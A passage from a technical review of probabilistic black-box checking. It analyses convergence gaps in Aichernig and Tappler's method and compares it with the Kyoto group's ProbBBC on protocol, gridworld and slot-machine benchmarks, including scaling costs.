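Real tests would take much longer. Aichernig and Tappler estimate that both approaches need about 1.7 million steps for this task. If each step took 10 milliseconds, testing would last about 4.7 hours, and the extra 704 seconds of computing would add about 4%. They conclude that the incremental approach is better whenever testing takes most of the time.

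The estimate leaves out the time for scoring and resets. The 1.7 million steps cover only the 30,000 learning tests, which average 55 inputs each. Even if each scoring run stopped after 16 inputs, 26,492 runs would add about 1.2 hours. The system also has to be reset before every test. If a reset took one second, resets for the learning tests alone would take more than eight hours. Both approaches would spend the same time on scoring and resets, so the additional computing time matters even less.

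## Limits of the method and the work that followed

### Why more rounds may not help

The searches in the case studies ended after at most 240 rounds. Aichernig and Tappler argue that a search with no such limit would find the best strategy. They rely on a result by Mao and colleagues, who showed that IOAlergia's models approach the true one as the data grows, provided that the tests keep trying every input in every state. They reason that this condition holds if p_rand never reaches zero, because infinitely many rounds will then include every input infinitely often.

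But p_rand must also not shrink too fast. With the usual settings, even an endless search makes, on average, only as many deliberate random choices as there are inputs in 15 batches. For the MQTT broker with a limit of 5, a batch has 100 tests of about 43 inputs each, so the expected total is about 64,500. Because this total is finite, the first Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the deliberate random choices eventually stop with probability 1. After that, the method follows the strategy whenever it has one.

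The argument is therefore incomplete. The method may still converge on a given system, because it also picks inputs at random when the strategy offers none. The steps after the deadline could supply many random inputs. An MQTT test with a limit of 5 has 39 such steps on average, and the inputs chosen in them don't affect the probability that PRISM maximises. If PRISM's table has no entries for these steps, the method picks their inputs at random in every round, but if the table has arbitrary entries, the method follows those instead.

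On some systems neither source would help. Suppose a system can crash only on the first input of a test, with probability 0.5 if that input is A and 0.6 if it is B, and never returns to its initial state during the test. If early tests make B look worse than A, the strategy will start with A. The table always has an entry for the first step, and further tests will confirm that A causes a crash half the time. Once the deliberate random inputs stop, nothing leads the method to try B first again.

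Keeping p_rand above a fixed minimum would close the gap. With a minimum of 0.01, every finite sequence of inputs would keep a fixed chance of appearing in each test, and 93% of tests with seven inputs would still follow the strategy throughout. Making p_rand fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/*i* in round *i*, would not be enough. Single random inputs would keep occurring, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the chance of random inputs at two particular steps of the same test would fall in proportion to 1/*i*², which has a finite sum. The tests might therefore eventually stop reaching a state that requires two departures from the strategy.

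Aichernig and Tappler's argument holds for the single-pass approach and for the variant that keeps half of its tests random, but both usually did worse in the experiments. The argument's guarantee is for unlimited data, so we can infer little from it about a search of 100 rounds.

The limit of 15 batches still helps in planning a search. More than 99% of the deliberate random inputs fall in the first 100 rounds, and all later rounds combined add less than a tenth of a batch. A tester with time to spare would probably gain more from starting a new search, or from decreasing p_rand more slowly, than from extending a search that has settled.

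### Long deadlines and large systems

Aichernig and Tappler cannot say how many tests the method needs for a given chance of success, because IOAlergia's guarantee holds only in the limit. The error bound on the scoring runs applies only to the strategy the search found.

Aichernig and Tappler also acknowledge that results tend to get worse as the step limit grows, and suggest that the cause is the number of possible traces. With the MQTT broker's nine inputs, there are 6,561 sequences of four inputs and about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ sequences of sixteen. Widening the robot's grid has the same effect, because the goal is then more steps away. Knowing which inputs the system rejects would help. For example, if walking into a wall never changes the robot's position, there is no need to test what happens afterwards.

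The largest of the five systems has 471 states, and real software can have far more. Aichernig and Tappler expect users to reduce the number of states by abstraction, for example by having the test adapter treat all invalid passwords as one input. Earlier work on learning protocol models also relied on abstraction. But an abstraction that hides too many differences between outputs can break the assumption that each output reveals the next state.

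Abstraction helps less when a system has many parts running in parallel. Going from two to four processes in the consensus protocol raises the minimum number of steps from 12 to 24 and increases the number of states. Aichernig and Tappler propose learning a small model of each part and combining the models before planning.

The main difficulty is getting enough informative traces, a problem the group's next algorithm addresses directly. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. IOAlergia's running time grows with the cube of the tree's size in the worst case, but in practice it grows roughly in proportion to that size.

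### A learner that chooses its own tests

IOAlergia works with whatever traces it receives, even if they are too few to tell two states apart. Tappler and colleagues adapted L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987 for deterministic automata, to learn MDPs. Their version instead identifies where evidence is missing and runs tests to collect it.

The algorithm relies on a definition of state that uses only inputs and outputs. Two traces lead to the same state if they end in the same output and, after any continuation, the next output has the same probabilities. A continuation is a sequence that starts and ends with an input, with the outputs observed in between. After a reset, the coffee machine is back in its initial state because no continuation can distinguish the trace that ended in the reset from one that has just begun.

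Nobody can test every continuation, so the algorithm keeps a table with a row for each selected trace and a column for each selected continuation. Each cell records how often each output followed that trace and continuation. The algorithm compares rows with the same kind of Hoeffding test that IOAlergia uses, and treats matching rows as one state.

The table grows in two ways. If extending a known trace by one input and output produces a row unlike all the others, the algorithm has found a new state. If two rows match but their extensions by the same input and output do not, the original traces must lead to different states, and the algorithm adds a longer continuation as a column to separate them. It also runs more tests for cells with too little data. When the table is complete and consistent, the algorithm builds a model from it and runs further tests to find behaviour that contradicts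 the model.

With about the same amount of data, this algorithm produced more accurate models than IOAlergia. Tappler and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to the smallest MDP that behaves like the system. But the algorithm is designed to learn the whole system, including parts irrelevant to the event.

### How ProbBBC combines the two ideas

Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga at Kyoto University built their 2023 method, ProbBBC, on this learner. Like Aichernig and Tappler's method, ProbBBC learns a model and uses PRISM to compute the best strategy. It then runs the strategy on the system, 5,000 times in most of the experiments, and compares the observed success rate with the probability PRISM computed from the model. ProbBBC uses any discrepancy to improve the model, whereas Aichernig and Tappler's method ignores the computed probability.

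If the two figures differ by more than chance would explain, ProbBBC searches its traces for the shortest one that the model predicts badly. Suppose the system has produced a certain output in a fraction *p* of the *n* cases where the same inputs and outputs came before it. The model's prediction counts as wrong if it differs from *p* by more than

√((ln 2 − ln δ) / (2*n*)),

where δ sets the accepted risk of a false alarm. The trace goes into the learner's table, and a new round begins. If the system produces an output that the model considers impossible, ProbBBC returns to learning at once.

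When the comparison finds no error, ProbBBC tests the model with purely random inputs, and these tests become longer each time they find nothing. This helps it avoid the gap in Aichernig and Tappler's argument, because the random testing does not fade away. Shijubo and colleagues still had to show that the comparisons with the strategy could not go on forever, which would keep the random tests from starting. In outline, they argue that once there is enough data, each error found is likely to add a state to the model. The model cannot grow larger than the real system, so the comparisons must end. Like the earlier results, the proof gives no limit on the number of tests.

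ProbBBC also handles requirements other than bounded reachability. In one benchmark, a robot must reach its goal without ever entering a hole.

### The two methods on the same benchmarks

The Kyoto researchers compared ProbBBC with Aichernig and Tappler's method, which they call ProbBlackReach, on 24 combinations of system and step limit, running each method 20 times on each combination. Besides the five systems from the 2019 paper, they used a larger gridworld with 72 states and a slot machine that shows only which reels have a bar. The table gives average success probabilities for seven of the combinations. The last column is for a version of ProbBBC that checks its models only with random inputs, not with the strategy.

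| System | Step limit *k* | Highest possible | ProbBlackReach | ProbBBC | ProbBBC without strategy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQTT broker | 17 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| TCP server | 17 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.019 |
| Slot machine | 14 | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.492 | 0.005 |
| Slot machine, fewer outputs | 14 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.495 | 0.424 |
| Small gridworld | 10 | 0.618 | 0.569 | 0.617 | 0.616 |
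| Large gridworld | 13 | 0.671 | 0.068 | 0.672 | 0.100 |
| Consensus protocol | 20 | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.113 |

ProbBBC's average was within 2.5% of the optimum on all 24 combinations. Shijubo and colleagues write that ProbBlackReach missed this margin on 11, but their results table shows 12: four for each of the two slot machines, one for each of the two gridworlds, and two for the consensus protocol, one at each limit.

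ProbBlackReach did as well as ProbBBC on the two network protocols, which are closest to the method's intended use. It was slightly more dependable on the MQTT broker, where, with a limit of 11, its worst run scored 0.645 and ProbBBC's worst scored 0.608, out of a possible 0.651. On several benchmarks, it also improved faster at first, because it concentrates early on routes that seem to lead to the event.

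The same concentration can also make the search fail. On the small gridworld, the method's average and spread fit one run that scored zero and 19 others that averaged about 0.60. On the large one, most runs seem to have scored close to zero. Shijubo and colleagues attribute these failures to greedy sampling and imprecise models. A search can also fail simply because no trace has reached the goal. Until one does, the learned model contains no goal, so every strategy has a success probability of zero and PRISM cannot rank them. Meanwhile, p_rand keeps falling, so the search chooses fewer inputs at random.

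Hiding some of the slot machine's outputs lowered ProbBlackReach's average at a limit of 14 from 0.482 to 0.427, but left ProbBBC's almost unchanged. States that look alike are harder for IOAlergia to tell apart. The change could even make the task easier for ProbBBC, since some of the hidden differences had no effect on the game. ProbBBC's models shrank from about 160 states to about 50. However, the version with fewer outputs also had a budget of 7 million steps instead of 15 million, so the missing outputs may not explain all of ProbBlackReach's decline.

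The comparison has other weaknesses. The Kyoto researchers tried nine combinations of settings for their own method but kept the 2019 settings for ProbBlackReach. On several systems, they also gave both methods more steps than Aichernig and Tappler had used, about five times as many on the slot machine and the small gridworld and about ten times as many on the MQTT broker. On the TCP server they gave both methods fewer steps, 1.2 million instead of about 1.7 million. ProbBlackReach had its worst result on the large gridworld, which the 2019 paper does not include, so that paper provides no settings for it.

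On the slot machine, 100 rounds at the original batch size take ProbBlackReach about 3 million steps. If it spent the remaining 12 million on additional rounds with the same decrease in p_rand, it explored almost nothing new in them. ProbBBC kept running random tests, so it could use the larger budget better. A slower decrease in p_rand might have narrowed the gap, but is unlikely to have closed it on the large gridworld. The program also differed slightly from the original, since *Artifact of "Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning"* (2023) contains a modified version of Aichernig and Tappler's code.

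Without the strategy tests (last column of the table), ProbBBC missed the 97.5% mark on 14 of the 24 combinations, two more than ProbBlackReach. On the TCP server with a limit of 17, its average fell from 0.768 to 0.019. ProbBBC's success therefore depends not only on the new learner but also on testing the system with the current best strategy, which is the central idea of Aichernig and Tappler's method.

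### Where the technique stands

ProbBBC still takes much longer on larger systems. Shijubo and colleagues ran it on 25 randomly generated gridworlds with 16 to 196 states. For the largest, it took about 3.5 hours on average to find a strategy within 2.5% of the optimum. The time grew roughly as the number of states to the power of 3.38, so doubling the number of states made the search take about ten times as long. If this trend continued, a system with 1,000 states would take about a month.

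They found that ProbBBC often spends a long time filling its table before it can build a model. They suggest building rough early models with a passive learner, such as the one Aichernig and Tappler used. This might combine ProbBlackReach's fast start with ProbBBC's better final results.

These times all come from simulations, and real software is much slower. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Learning a model of a real implementation took about a day, excluding tests of the finished model, while learning from a simulated copy takes about 40 seconds. At 10 milliseconds per step, the 15 million steps that the Kyoto researchers allowed for the slot machine would take almost 42 hours, not counting resets.

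The evidence is stronger for deterministic systems. The 77 models in Pellen and colleagues' evaluation come from real software, and in this latest version, the share of violations found in the difficult industrial benchmarks rises from 94% to 96%. In the experiments with random systems, the two network protocols had only planted crashes. Shijubo and colleagues name larger and more practical case studies as future work.

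The Graz group has made the learning algorithms easier to use with AALpy, a Python library that includes both active and passive learners for random systems. Muškardin (2024) describes the library in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Aichernig supervised and Tappler co-supervised. The Kyoto researchers used AALpy to build ProbBBC, which outperformed ProbBlackReach.

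*Active model learning of stochastic reactive systems (extended version)*, by Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, continued the work on learners that choose their own tests. The corresponding chapter of the thesis uses stochastic Mealy machines, which can make models smaller because they attach outputs to transitions instead of states. Suppose a vending machine displays either "thank you" or "refund" and then behaves the same way for the next customer in both cases. An MDP needs two states for this, because each state has only one output, while a Mealy machine needs only one state.

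The thesis also applies learned models to agents, which are programs trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings, like the robot that sees only the type of ground, can use the state of a learned model as extra information. A learned model can also be the basis for a shield, which blocks actions during training if the model predicts they are too dangerous. Muškardin also shows how to learn models of more complex environments, with continuous measurements and random behaviour, and uses them to test trained agents against each other.
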